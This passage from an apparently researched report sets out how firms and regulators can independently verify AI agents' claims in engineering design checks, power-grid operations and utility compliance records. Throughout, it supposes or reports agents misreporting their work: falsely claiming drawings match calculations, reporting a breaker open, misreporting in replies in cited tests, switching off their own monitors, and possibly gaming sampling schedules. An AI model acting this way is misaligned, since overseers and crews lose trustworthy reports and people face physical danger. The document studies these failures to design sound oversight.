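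The check also covers whether the drawings match the calculations. This matters with agents because an agent could calculate the right size for a beam, draw a smaller beam and report that the drawing matches.

The checking clauses do not mention AI, and an agent could defeat their purpose without anyone breaking them. If the designer and the checker both use agents built on the same model, both agents may tend to assume that beam ends are fixed, and the two sets of calculations would not be independent. A checker's agent with access to a shared project folder might also open the designer's calculations, even though nobody had exchanged them. The checking firm could prevent the first problem by having a person choose the supports and loads, and the second by giving its agent only the drawings and the agreed design criteria.

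Many designs get less than a full second calculation, so the reader of a certificate needs to know how much was checked. IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate*, a form from the UK's Institution of Structural Engineers, distinguishes a review of the design process, spot checks on critical parts, a basic check for failures that could cause collapse, and a full check of every element. The process review confirms that somebody did all the required calculations, which is close to the claim that all load cases were run, but it could miss the fixed ends.

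The form also has the checker confirm that the results are consistent with inputs and expectations. The agent's 167 kNm is consistent with its inputs, so the checker could catch the error only by comparing that figure with a rough estimate made before seeing the agent's answer.

### What a second calculation can miss

The designer and checker have to work from the same basic facts. The 2021 edition of Highways England's *Technical approval of highway structures* introduced a requirement that the designer agree the design criteria with the checker before submitting them for approval. This avoids pointless disagreements, but an error in the criteria will affect both calculations. If the beam will actually carry 25 kN per meter but the agreed criteria list 20, the designer and checker will both get 250 kNm when the right answer is 312.5. If an agent drafted the criteria, the engineer and the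 checker should each trace the loads back to the client's requirements and the design code before signing.

A check can also cover too little. A bridge may be at greater risk during construction than afterward, because a crew may lift it from different points or prop it where the finished bridge has no support. A part that is compressed in the finished bridge may be under tension for a few days during construction. If a reviewer agrees, for a reduced fee, to check only the completed bridge, the certificate could be accurate, but a reader might assume it covers construction too. Standards for Highways requires a comprehensive examination of all aspects of the design. It also requires the designer to state any assumptions about construction that are significant to the design, and to get fresh agreement if the builder's method would affect the structure differently.

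A design can also change after it has been checked, and agents may make this problem worse because they can revise a design so quickly. Under the UK procedure, a deviation from the agreed design basis makes the approval invalid. A firm could enforce this with software that compares a fingerprint of the drawings the checker signed with a fingerprint of the drawings sent to the builder. It would then not have to rely on the agent's statement that nothing significant had changed.

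### Records from the site

A correct design is of little use if the builder's concrete is too weak. Crews therefore take samples as they pour, and a laboratory crushes them, commonly after 28 days. A cube with 150-millimeter sides that breaks at 900 kN has a strength of 40 megapascals (MPa), the force divided by the area of one face.

Suppose the drawings require at least 40 MPa from every concrete test cube, and an agent that compiles the site's quality file reports that all 60 cubes passed. The engineer should get the results directly from the laboratory and compare them with the agent's list. If the agent had listed a cube at 46 MPa when it actually broke at 810 kN, or 36 MPa, this would reveal the error. The engineer should also compare the list with the site's sampling record. If the crew made 63 cubes, three results are missing, and they may be failures.

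Comparing records won't catch a laboratory technician who crushes a cube of stronger concrete in place of the real one, because the machine's reading, the laboratory's report and the agent's copy would all accurately give the result for the wrong cube. The engineer needs evidence from the concrete itself. An independent inspector can watch the crew make and label some of the cubes and watch the technician crush them, or a second laboratory can test cores drilled from the finished structure. Results that vary too little are also a warning sign, because the strength of real concrete varies from batch to batch.

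Inspections need the same care, especially when later work hides what the inspector looked at. Once the crew has poured the concrete, nobody can easily see whether the steel bars are in the right place. If the agent reports that an inspector approved the bars, the site manager should find the inspector's own entry, made from an account the agent can't use, before letting the crew pour.

### What engineering firms report

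There is little evidence on how firms check AI-assisted engineering in practice. One recent source is *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026), a study by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US association of engineering companies. The institute interviewed 21 people, including leaders of engineering firms, public owners of infrastructure, insurers, lawyers, software suppliers and licensing officials. It chose them for their experience and states that the study does not measure how common any view is.

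The people it interviewed broadly agreed that engineers remain responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. Several said that AI should be treated like any other engineering tool, such as structural analysis software, whose results engineers have always had to validate. The comparison is right about responsibility but less helpful about checking, because an ordinary solver does not choose the supports, decide which load cases to run or write a summary of what it did. An agent may do all three, so a firm that applies its existing software checks to an agent would test the calculation but not the choices behind it. The institute notes that generative AI can produce work that looks correct but contains subtle errors or omissions.

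It also predicts that better AI will make review harder in one respect. As obvious mistakes become rarer, engineers will have to find the subtle ones in work that is usually right. This prediction fits with the evidence that reviewers grow less careful over a long run of harmless items. It is another reason to prefer doing fresh calculations to reviewing the agent's.

The institute recommends that people review AI-generated engineering work before it influences a project decision, and that firms update their quality procedures to cover such work. It found that organizations with disciplined procedures and good data expressed more confidence in adopting AI. Their confidence is weak evidence that the procedures work. A firm would learn more by planting errors, such as a beam wrongly given fixed ends, and measuring what share its checkers catch.

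The people interviewed generally wanted less record-keeping than North Carolina does. They wanted engineers to record which assumptions they had accepted or rejected and how they reached their decisions, but not every interaction with an AI tool. That is probably enough when an engineer has used AI to draft text or compare options, but it is not enough when an agent has run the analysis, because an engineer's note that "all load cases were checked" may only repeat what the agent reported. The solver files cost little to keep and would show whether all the load cases were checked.

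Most of the clients in the study cared little whether a firm used AI, as long as the work was good. One public owner said, "I care whether the answer is right." A couple of participants had seen owners begin adding AI clauses to their contracts, on matters such as acceptable uses, confidentiality and disclosure. Where a contract requires disclosure, NSPE's exception applies and the engineer has to tell the client. Owners could use the same contracts to require a separate check of important structures, by a firm that neither sees the designer's calculations nor uses the same AI model.

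## Utility operations: confirming actions by measurement

Equipment in a power grid or a waterworks responds as soon as it receives a command, which leaves less time to catch a false report than in accounting or engineering. A false ledger entry can often wait for the month-end reconciliation, and a badly designed beam can't hurt anyone until somebody builds it. But if an agent falsely reports that it has closed a valve, and a repair crew relies on that report, an accident could happen within seconds of the crew opening the pipe, long before a month-end audit would find the error.

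Operators have to check an agent's report before anyone takes a step that depends on it. This is easier with physical equipment than in office work. A closed valve stops water and an open circuit breaker stops current, and meters can measure both flows independently of the agent's report.

### Four levels of authority

The evidence a utility needs depends on what it lets the agent do. The table shows four levels of authority for an agent that helps run the pumps in a water network.

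| Authority | Example | Evidence the utility needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The agent recommends a pump speed, and an operator sets it | Comparisons of the agent's statements with the meters, including problems it failed to mention |
| Act after approval | The agent sets the speed once an operator approves the exact value | A grant for that value, the control system's record of the command, and a meter reading that confirms the result |
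| Act within limits | The agent sets any speed between 60% and 80% | Records of each command and its result, and tests showing that other equipment refuses a speed outside the range |
| Act freely | The agent may send any command | Proof that dangerous commands are rare enough to accept with no other protection |

Even an agent that only gives advice can cause harm. An operator who believes its false report that a tank is half full may keep pumping until the tank overflows.

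Few utilities could gather enough evidence to justify letting an agent act freely. If a utility could accept one dangerous command in 100,000, it would need to see about 300,000 commands without a dangerous one to be 95% confident that the agent met that standard, by the same arithmetic as for random checks of reports. An agent that sends 20 commands a day would take 41 years to send that many. Simulations would be much quicker, but they test the agent only on the faults that people thought to include. It is far easier to show that a separate device refuses dangerous commands than to show that the agent will never send one.

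An agent's authority should depend on the action. A utility could reasonably let it adjust pump speeds within limits but only advise on whether a pipe is safe to open.

### What grid operators use AI for

Published accounts from grid operators, the organizations that balance supply and demand on a grid, mostly describe AI that forecasts, detects problems or gives advice. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) summarizes a meeting of six operators from Australia, California, Denmark, Great Britain, Ireland and Texas. Most were exploring AI and machine learning for use in operations. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, was also trying out AI, but *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cautions that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

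ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, serves more than 27 million customers. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools then in use. One forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand from large customers who can vary their consumption, and the other flags unusual market prices. Neither tool appears to control equipment, but a wrong output could mislead a human operator. ERCOT thinks language models could be useful in a supporting role, but warns that they lack safety guardrails and are poorly adapted to physical principles.

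*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes a similar pattern across critical infrastructure. Nine security agencies in seven countries wrote the guidance, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. According to the guidance, utilities typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models in their business networks, sometimes on data copied out of the plant.

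These accounts date from 2024 and 2025, and some utilities may have given AI more authority since. Utility Dive quotes a director at the Electric Power Research Institute as saying that executives who were skeptical of AI five years earlier now use it in innovative projects. But a utility can run many such projects without letting AI open a breaker.

Grids already depend on devices that act without anyone's approval, such as protective relays, which open a breaker within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault. Engineers trust a relay because it follows a fixed rule and they can feed it a test current to see whether it trips. As with accounting controls, a passed test is weaker evidence for an AI agent, partly because engineers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes.

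### Checking a breaker with meters

Suppose a substation has one incoming power line and two feeders, A and B, which carry power out to customers. A crew needs to repair feeder A, so an agent has to disconnect it by opening its circuit breaker. The agent reports that the breaker is open and that feeder A's meter reads 0 megawatts (MW).

Finding the command in the control system's records would show only that the agent sent it. The breaker's position indicator is better evidence, although a broken linkage could leave it showing "open" while the contacts are closed. Power readings measure the result directly. The operator finds that 120 MW is coming in and feeder B is carrying 70 MW.

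Apart from small losses, the power that enters the substation has to leave it. If feeder A were carrying nothing, the incoming line and feeder B would have nearly the same reading. Instead, the incoming line's reading is 50 MW higher.

Ordinary meter error can't explain a gap this large. Suppose each of the three readings has a standard deviation (a typical error) of 1 MW. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73 MW. The 50 MW gap is about 29 times that. An operator who investigated every gap of more than three standard deviations would investigate any gap above about 5 MW.

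The operator doesn't yet know which reading is wrong. Feeder A may be carrying 50 MW, but the incoming meter could also be reading 50 MW too high, or feeder B's meter 50 MW too low. The mismatch is still reason enough to keep the crew away from the line.

Checking a reported breaker position against power readings works poorly when little power is flowing. If feeder A carries only 2 MW at night, a false report that its breaker is open creates a mismatch of just 2 MW, which could easily be meter error. A line can also be live while carrying no power, if nobody at the other end is using any. The crew therefore still has to test the line for voltage and ground it before touching it, no matter who reported the breaker open. The operator also needs readings from the same moment, because a change in demand between readings could create a false mismatch or hide a real one.

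### Finding the false reading

Grid control rooms make this kind of comparison on a much larger scale, using a calculation called state estimation. Software takes readings from across the grid, finds the flows and voltages that fit them best, and flags readings far from that fit. It can identify a bad reading only if there are more readings than the minimum needed to work out the flows.

Suppose the substation's operator also has a reading of 50 MW from a meter at the far end of feeder A. There are now four readings and only two unknowns, the flows on the two feeders. The usual method chooses the flows that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the values those flows would produce. The best fit is 30 MW on feeder A and 80 MW on feeder B.

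| Meter | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Feeder A, at the substation | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Feeder B | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| Feeder A, at the far end | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The squares of these differences add up to 1,500. With typical errors of 1 MW, the expected total is about 2, the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, so at least one reading must be bad. The largest difference is for the agent's reported 0 MW. (Real software also adjusts for how strongly each reading shifts the fit toward itself, but that doesn't change the result here.) Removing the agent's reading leaves three that agree exactly on 50 MW for feeder A and 70 MW for feeder B. Removing any other reading would leave a conflict.

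The extra meter therefore lets the operator identify the false reading as well as detect that there is one. The method is less reliable when several false readings are consistent with one another.

### When false readings agree

Now suppose the operator gets all four readings from the agent, which reports 70 MW on the incoming line, 70 MW on feeder B and zero at both ends of feeder A. State estimation can only detect readings that conflict, and these agree, so it finds nothing wrong even though feeder A is still carrying 50 MW.

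The readings used to check an agent must reach the operator by a route the agent can't alter, and one such reading may not be enough. If the operator's only direct reading is 120 MW on the incoming line, the agent could falsely report 120 MW on feeder B and zero on feeder A, and the figures would still balance. To check that feeder A carries no power, the operator needs a direct reading from feeder A itself, or from both the incoming line and feeder B.

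An agent could produce figures like these without intending to deceive. If it can't reach feeder B's meter, it might assume feeder A carries zero and subtract that from the incoming 120 MW to get a figure for feeder B. A figure calculated this way always balances, so it adds no evidence.

Readings can also pass through an agent without anyone intending it. The agent may copy them into the shift log, or it may have permission to change the scaling factor that converts a meter's signal into megawatts. A second screen showing the same sensor doesn't provide independent confirmation. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network instead of giving AI systems standing access to that network. This is meant to keep attackers out, but it also helps keep readings independent of the agent, because an agent that receives only a copy can't alter what the operator sees.

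### The alarm failure of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The Register (2004) reports that investigators listed a "silent failure" at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, among the direct causes. Its alarm function stopped working without any notice to the operators.

The table combines times from IT World Canada and the official final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

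| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:27 | A high-voltage line shuts off and reconnects |
| 2:41 | The alarm server fails, and a backup takes over |
| 2:54 | The backup fails, and IT staff start work on the servers |
| 3:05 | The first of three high-voltage lines hits a tree and fails |
| 3:08 | IT staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarms still don't work |
| 3:32 | The second line fails |
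| 3:41 | The third line fails |
| 3:42 | A control-room operator tells IT staff about the alarm problem |

Each failure shifted more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's operators could have followed events through telephone calls and direct equipment readings. But according to the Task Force, they didn't know that the alarms had failed, so they didn't monitor the other available readings. They had taken the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. Operators could make the same mistake with an AI agent that monitors a plant and reports "no problems found", because the agent may have stopped checking.

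AEP, a neighboring utility, also told FirstEnergy's operators that the line had shut off and reconnected at 2:27, which contradicted their screens. The operator dismissed this as inaccurate or irrelevant and did not investigate why it differed from what FirstEnergy's own tools showed. An independent reading helps little unless someone is responsible for explaining why it differs from the utility's own data.

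The IT staff didn't learn of the alarm problem until 3:42. If they had reported at 3:08 that the main server was running again, the report would have been true, but the operators still had no alarms. Checking whether a test alarm reached the control room would have revealed the problem.

MISO, which coordinated reliability across the region, couldn't make up for this because its state estimator wasn't working either. The software couldn't find a solution because its model didn't include another line's outage. IT World Canada reports that an engineer had switched off the software's automatic trigger to run a manual check, then went to lunch and forgot to switch it back on. After staff corrected the model, the estimator produced a result at 3:41, the same minute that the third line failed.

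The investigators' interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, criticizes FirstEnergy for having no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. A utility can guard against this with a regular test signal and a separate system that warns operators if the signal stops. If an AI agent watches for faults, the utility could plant a harmless test event every shift and check that the agent reports it.

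NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, traced the causes of the 2003 blackout to the decisions and failures to act of people and organizations, rather than to equipment. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (NERC, 2004) gives "the alarm processor failed" as an example of what was not a cause. A utility that lets its operators rely on an unchecked AI agent could expect to be held responsible in the same way.

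### Safety systems outside the agent's reach

A meter may reveal a dangerous action too late to stop it. Plants with serious hazards therefore often have a separate safety system, with its own sensor, controller and valve. For example, if the pressure in a gas pipeline goes above a fixed limit, the safety system shuts the valve regardless of the ordinary control system's commands.

An agent may operate the ordinary controls, but it should not be able to change the pressure limit, disable the sensor or bypass the valve. Telling it not to is weak protection, given that OpenAI's agents switched off their own monitors during routine software work. The utility should keep the limit in equipment the agent cannot log in to. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) has assessors ask early in a design whether the safety-related parts are suitably segregated from the rest.

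Simpler limits can go in the ordinary controller, as long as the agent can't edit them. A limit on each command may not be enough, because an agent that can raise a pump's speed by at most 2 percentage points at a time could still raise it by 60 with thirty commands. The controller also needs a limit on the final speed, and perhaps on how quickly the speed changes.

A safety system may sit idle for years, so a fault can go unnoticed. Crews look for hidden faults with proof tests, in which they operate the system to check that it works. Suppose a shutoff valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average. If a crew tests it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the valve is out of action 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of the time. If they test it every five years, a fault goes unnoticed for about two and a half years, and the valve is out of action 2.5% of the time.

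An agent that keeps the maintenance records could undermine this by reporting tests that never happened. If nobody had tested the valve for five years, its real figure would be 2.5%, but the records would imply 0.5%. The utility can check each reported test against the safety controller's own log and a flow meter, which should show the flow stopping when the valve closed.

The risk of an accident also depends on how often the plant needs its safety system. If the pressure reaches the limit once in ten years, and the valve fails to close 0.5% of the time, the utility can expect one accident in 2,000 years. If an agent's mistakes push the pressure to the limit once a year, the utility can expect one accident in 200 years with the same safety system. A manager who tolerates these mistakes because the valve should prevent an accident has made one ten times as likely. According to the 61508 Association,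 designers often don't fully understand how often the safety system is actually needed. A utility should use the system's records to count how often it is needed before and after introducing an agent.

### Who assesses the safety system

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that use electronics and software, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), based partly on how often a system fails when needed. For a system that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means it fails less than one time in 10, SIL 2 less than one in 100, SIL 3 less than one in 1,000 and SIL 4 less than one in 10,000. On this measure, the valve would meet SIL 2 with yearly tests but only SIL 1 with tests every five years.

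The standard requires an evidence-based assessment of whether the system is safe enough. According to the 61508 Association, assessors must finish it before the hazard is introduced. The association distinguishes this assessment from an audit, which checks whether people followed the procedures. Assessors also judge whether the requirements were complete, because a system can meet every written requirement and still be unsafe if somebody forgot one.

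The assessor must be more independent at higher levels. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, from a maker of control equipment, reproduces the standard's minimum requirements.

| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or department, depending on the circumstances |
| SIL 3 | An independent department or organization, depending on the circumstances |
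| SIL 4 | An independent organization |

This resembles the UK's rules for checking highway structures, but an "independent organization" can be less independent than the term suggests. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* explains that a company may be able to use its own staff for the assessment if their management and resources are separate from those of the people responsible for development. ABB, another supplier, says that the related standard for process industries, IEC 61511, is less rigid about independence and does not tie it to the SIL. In Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), a trainer reports that engineers still widely misunderstand the requirement. A regulator who reads that a system had an "independent assessment" should therefore ask which standard applied and who employed the assessor.

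When the utility introduces an agent or expands an existing agent's authority, it should ask the assessor for another review. Even if the safety equipment stays the same, it may have to act more often.

### Language models and safety decisions

CISA's voluntary guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Language models can invent plausible but false information, and an operator who relies on it may put the plant in an unsafe condition.

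In its general guidance on AI, CISA advises utilities to limit AI's control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says plants should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails, so staff have to keep their manual skills. It recommends logging AI under its own identity, which would have settled who made one of the disputed changes in the water-dosing case.

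One of CISA's most useful recommendations is to train operators to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. An operator who doubts an agent's report that a pump has stopped can put a hand on the casing and feel whether it is vibrating. CISA also suggests asking AI systems to document how they reached their decisions, but this is weaker protection because a language model's explanation is another self-report. CISA says it is an open question whether the tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

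Many safety decisions don't need a language model, even if models have improved since the guidance came out in December 2025. A pressure switch can close a valve at a fixed limit, and engineers can test the switch thoroughly. For a decision that takes more judgment, such as whether a crew can enter a tank, an agent could collect the gas readings and the list of closed valves, and a supervisor could check them and decide.

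CISA doesn't rule out all AI close to equipment. It notes that some modern controllers already run small predictive models, including some that help keep a process in a known safe state.

### The case for wider autonomy

Speed is probably the best argument for giving AI more authority. ERCOT writes that speed and accuracy are critical to running a grid, although it proposes AI that advises operators rather than replaces them. In 2003, FirstEnergy lost three lines in 36 minutes. Reducing scheduled power transfers, a common way to relieve a heavily loaded line, usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to work. Operators had the authority to cut off some customers immediately, but they didn't know enough about the state of the grid to see that they should.

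People are also imperfect monitors. The grid engineers' association CIGRE set up a working group on AI partly because control-room staff face too much data and a growing mental load. An AI agent would not get tired and might have taken AEP's call more seriously than FirstEnergy's operator did.

These are good reasons to have an agent watch the grid and raise warnings, but they don't show that it should control the grid freely. FirstEnergy's operators mainly lacked information. An agent that relied on the same alarm system would also have missed the failed lines, and an agent with wrong information can do damage faster than a person.

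Where seconds matter, fixed automation is usually a better choice than a language model. CISA warns that AI systems may be too slow to meet the timing requirements of some control systems. The Task Force notes that some regions had equipment that automatically cut off customers when the voltage fell too low, while northern Ohio had few such protections.

Autonomy is easier to justify for small, frequent changes that are easy to reverse, such as adjusting pump speeds to save electricity. Having to approve a hundred of these a day would mostly tire an operator. A utility could let the agent make them within limits set in separate equipment and use a meter to confirm each result. If the agent reported a pump speed of 68% and the meter showed 75%, the control system could return the pumps to their normal automatic settings, and engineers could find out later which figure was wrong.

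## Utility compliance reports: when the operator reports on itself

A control-room operator who doubts an agent's report can check a meter, but the utility's regulator usually learns of an event weeks or months later, from a report the utility wrote. Companies test their own discharges, log their own inspections and time their own crews because regulators have too few staff to do this themselves. Southern Water, in the south of England, ran 365 wastewater treatment works at the time of a decision by Ofwat (2019), the economic regulator for water companies in England and Wales.

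Self-reporting works as long as a company stands to lose more by filing a false report than by admitting a failure. Official investigations of Southern Water and of a Californian gas utility describe what happened when that wasn't true. Both cases involved records that a utility might have an AI agent write, although neither involved AI agents. Each record was a short entry among thousands, stating that a job was on time or a site had passed.

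### Samples that nobody could take

In 2009, responsibility for sampling treated wastewater in England moved from the Environment Agency to water companies, under an arrangement called operator self-monitoring. On a scheduled day, the company takes a sample at the outlet of a treatment works, tests it and reports the result.

A small works may have no water at its outlet to sample outside the morning and evening peaks, or during maintenance. The agency's guidance treated such a "no flow" event as a pass and didn't require the company to come back, whereas a separate sampling program under a European directive required a return visit on another day.

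Southern Water's staff created no-flow events by sending tankers to carry wastewater from one works to another, or by pumping treated water back around the works so that none reached the outlet. They knew when to do this because lists of sampling dates circulated among operating staff who should never have seen them. Some staff said senior managers had pressured them.

These practices ran from 2010 to 2017. In its 2015–16 annual report, the company described its 99.3% compliance as the best in its history. When it later restated its figures for the five reporting years from 2013–14, the number of failures (counting a works once for each year it failed) rose from 14 to 31. Ofwat calculated that the false figures had saved the company about £75 million in penalties for poor performance.

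The scheme came to light after Ofwat sent Southern Water a detailed request for information in June 2017. That November, while gathering the material, the company found irregularities in its sampling and began an internal investigation. It compared each of 584 no-flow events with signals from equipment at the works, tanker records and sampling data from the same period. It judged 99 events highly likely to be artificial and another 71 probably artificial. The true number could be higher, because the remaining events included some with few records as well as some with a good explanation.

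Southern Water agreed to return about £123 million to customers and paid a £3 million penalty. It also agreed to have its progress reports to Ofwat independently checked, and to stop paying staff bonuses for personal wastewater goals in years when the company missed its own wastewater goals. The trade publication Megaproject reports that a later Ofwat assessment led shareholders to spend another £2 million but resulted in no further fine. The rule that counted a missing sample as a pass came from the Environment Agency, so none of these commitments could change it.

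### Late jobs recorded as on time

In California, anyone planning to dig notifies a call center, and the owners of buried pipes and cables have two working days to mark the lines, unless the excavator agrees to a later time. Each request creates a ticket, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) counted how many of its own tickets were late.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Investigative Report into the Operations and Practices of Pacific Gas & Electric* (2018) describes how employees kept late tickets out of the count. They usually recorded that the excavator had agreed to a new start time when it had not. One ticket was due at 7:00 a.m. on August 6, 2015. At 6:44 that morning, an employee entered a start time for the following day without the excavator's agreement, and the software treated the ticket as on time. An older fault had made this even easier, because opening a ticket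 was enough to stop the clock.

| Year | Late tickets PG&E reported | Late tickets in a 2018 recount |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 13,391 | 27,736 |
| 2015 | 3,385 | 32,985 |
| 2016 | 44 | 30,684 |

In March 2017, PG&E told the commission that it had achieved this decline by setting a goal of zero late tickets. The goal had affected the records. Employees described intense pressure from the director in charge, and the company had too few people to mark everything on time.

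The false entries put people at risk. In November 2014, an excavator in San Jose asked PG&E to mark a site. About an hour before the deadline, a PG&E employee left a message and recorded "No Response from Excavator". The excavator's crew saw yellow marks, possibly left from earlier work, and assumed PG&E had been there. They dug by hand until they found a steel pipe, which they mistook for the gas line. It was an electrical conduit. They then brought in a backhoe, which hit the gas line about five feet down. *Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Allen* (Allen, 2020), a ruling by an administrative law judge at the commission, records that late responses contributed to 67 such strikes on PG&E's gas lines.

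PG&E had many warnings that its ticket records were unreliable. An internal audit of tickets from September 2009 found employees recording false agreements to keep tickets from going overdue. A November 2012 document for senior managers listed the on-time rate as 98.7%, but several pages later it showed that crews responded to about 60% of tickets on time. A federal pipeline agency alerted the commission in April 2016. In February and March 2017, commission staff reviewed individual tickets with PG&E employees and found voicemails recorded as agreements. Reviewers from other gas companies also visited that March, and employees told them that PG&E was hiding its real performance. In June, the company admitted to the commission that its counts had left out late tickets.

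Allen raised PG&E's negotiated penalty from $65 million to $110 million, in a decision open to appeal. The package included more staff to mark lines, new ticket software and four years of audits with field checks. Senior executives also had to visit marking crews at least once every three years.

### What exposed the false records

Independent records did not expose either scheme at first, which is inconvenient for the argument about such records. In England, a regulator's demand for information led to the discovery. In California, a tip did, and the evidence that followed came largely from employees who talked and from notes employees had written. Employees who recorded a false agreement often added, truthfully, that they had left a message.

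Other records were more useful for working out how much was false. Southern Water's equipment signals and tanker records were independent of the samples, although the company owned them, and staff had discussed their methods openly in emails. PG&E had fewer records to check against. Its consultants wrote rules that sorted hundreds of thousands of tickets using the employees' own notes, and the California Public Utilities Commission knew of nobody who had asked the excavators what they remembered. A ticket recording a completely invented conversation could therefore still be counted as on time.

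The 2012 figures give some reason to doubt the consultants' view that their method was more likely to count too many late tickets than too few. The recount found 13,062 late tickets out of 760,177, or less than 2%, while managers had heard that year that about 40% were late. The managers' figure may have been a guess or measured something else. But a recount based on false notes could also produce a gap like this, and without the excavators' side of the conversations, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

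An agent might not leave the clues that exposed these schemes. It has no colleagues who might confide in a visiting reviewer, and it may write notes that fit its false entry perfectly. But some of the agents in Guo and colleagues' tests logged the truth and misreported only in their replies, so searching an agent's notes for words such as "voicemail" would still be worth the small effort. A regulator that has relied on tips and careless notes will need independent records more once agents write the entries.

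### What changes when an agent fills in the form

An agent that only compiles a report from records people wrote is easier to check than one that also writes the records. If the agent reports 44 late tickets, ordinary software can recount them from the ticket system. The recount will show whether the agent miscounted, but it would have matched PG&E's figure of 44 because the tickets themselves were false.

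An agent that writes the entries has to decide which code applies, and the codes may mislead it. In December 2012, PG&E told its staff that a voicemail no longer counted as contact with an excavator. The ticket software kept offering "Voicemail" as a contact method, and in 2016 a supervisor complained to colleagues that the menu was "a set-up". Commission staff still found the option on many tickets in February 2017. An agent given that menu and told to avoid late tickets could well choose "Voicemail" in good faith. An employee who made the same mistake would affect only their own tickets, but an agent could repeat it on every ticket in the company. If somebody notices, the agent's mistake is also quicker to fix, because the utility can correct one set of instructions and rerun all the old tickets.

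Both companies' systems recorded a missing result as a good one. In one, a sample nobody took was recorded as a pass, and in the other, a line nobody had marked was recorded as a job on a new schedule. Agents under pressure to finish are likely to find such codes, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a form with no space for "I don't know" makes the problem worse. If an agent controlled the pumps at a treatment works, could see the sampling calendar and had a target of zero failed samples, it might arrive at Southern Water's method without anyone suggesting it. The utility should therefore keep the agent from seeing the calendar, and Southern Water should have kept it from its staff.

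Regulators could make these codes much less useful for hiding late tickets by asking utilities to report them separately. In the 2009 audit, 3.8% of PG&E's tickets for the month had a renegotiated start time. Suppose a utility has 1,000 tickets, of which it marks 952 within two days, marks 10 late and records 38 as renegotiated. It can report 99% on time by counting the renegotiated tickets. If none of those 38 excavators agreed to a new time, the true figure is 95.2%. A regulator has no reason to question the 99% alone, but if the utility also reports the 38 renegotiated tickets, the regulator can phone some of the excavators to check whether they agreed.

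A sudden improvement is another reason to question a compliance report. Between 2015 and 2016, PG&E's reported late tickets fell by 99%, while the number of tickets rose from about 820,000 to 898,000.

### Checking a single entry

Suppose an agent manages the tickets and writes this entry: "Excavator agreed by phone to a new start on Thursday. Line marked Thursday, 6:10 a.m." The entry makes or implies four claims, and each needs different evidence.

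| Claim | Evidence the agent didn't write |
|---|---|
| The excavator's request arrived on Monday | The call center's own record, which California law requires somebody to keep for at least three years |
| The excavator agreed to wait | The excavator's reply, sent to the call center and not through the agent |
| Someone marked the line at 6:10 | A photo with its time and location, which the worker's device sends to storage the agent can't edit |
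| The marks are in the right place | A second worker's measurements at a random sample of sites, before digging starts |

A telephone company's record would be weaker evidence for the second claim, because it could show that a call took place and lasted 20 seconds, but not what anyone said.

The utility can give these checks legal force by writing them into its procedures. US pipeline rules often set a general goal and leave the company to write procedures for meeting it. The California Public Utilities Commission explains that the company is then legally required to follow them. If PG&E's procedure required the excavator's written reply for a new start time, an agent that accepted a voicemail would put the company in breach, and an inspector could tell from the missing reply.

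Totals need a different kind of check, because a regulator can't trace every entry behind them. Ofwat has historically asked companies to grade their figures. A letter from A to D describes how the company gathered the data, from sound, properly documented records down to unconfirmed verbal reports, and a number gives the likely error. An outside consultant graded Southern Water's 2016 and 2017 spill data B4, meaning the method had minor shortcomings and the figures might be off by up to 25%.

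If a company reports 40 spills with that grade, the true number could be from 32 to 53. A limit of 45 falls within that range, so the report would not show whether the company had met it. An agent's unsupported count should probably get a D, however precise it looks, and someone other than the agent should assign the grade.

### Whether an honest mistake is an excuse

A utility might argue that it never meant to mislead anyone and that the software made the error. PG&E's case tests this argument fairly closely because its false tickets had mixed causes. Some employees falsified tickets deliberately, some took advantage of the software fault, and others made their entries in good faith. Nobody could establish how many of the false tickets came from each group.

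Allen treated every inaccurate ticket as a violation regardless of motive, but considered the state's minimum penalty of $500 per ticket appropriate for unintentional errors and a higher one appropriate for deliberate errors. PG&E had recorded up to 135,137 late tickets as on time, so the minimum alone would support a penalty of up to $67.5 million.

PG&E received about 17,000 tickets a week in 2016. By the same reasoning, an agent that misclassified 4% of them would create about 690 violations a week, or roughly $345,000 at the minimum rate.

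Failing to fix a known problem can add to the penalty. Allen counted about 1,520 days on which PG&E's senior managers left the false count uncorrected, and thought $5,000 to $20,000 a day reasonable, which adds $7.6 million to $30.4 million. The managers' ignorance was no defense, since employees knew and the managers had failed to find out. A utility that never tests its agent's entries could be in the same position. This is one state's approach, and another regulator might be more lenient with a company that found the error itself and reported it promptly.

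### Sending sensor data straight to the regulator

Regulators could rely less on self-reporting if sensors at each site sent them readings directly. If the sensors ran continuously, staff would have no sampling dates to predict, and no employee or agent would write up the results. Such readings would have made Southern Water's scheme harder to hide.

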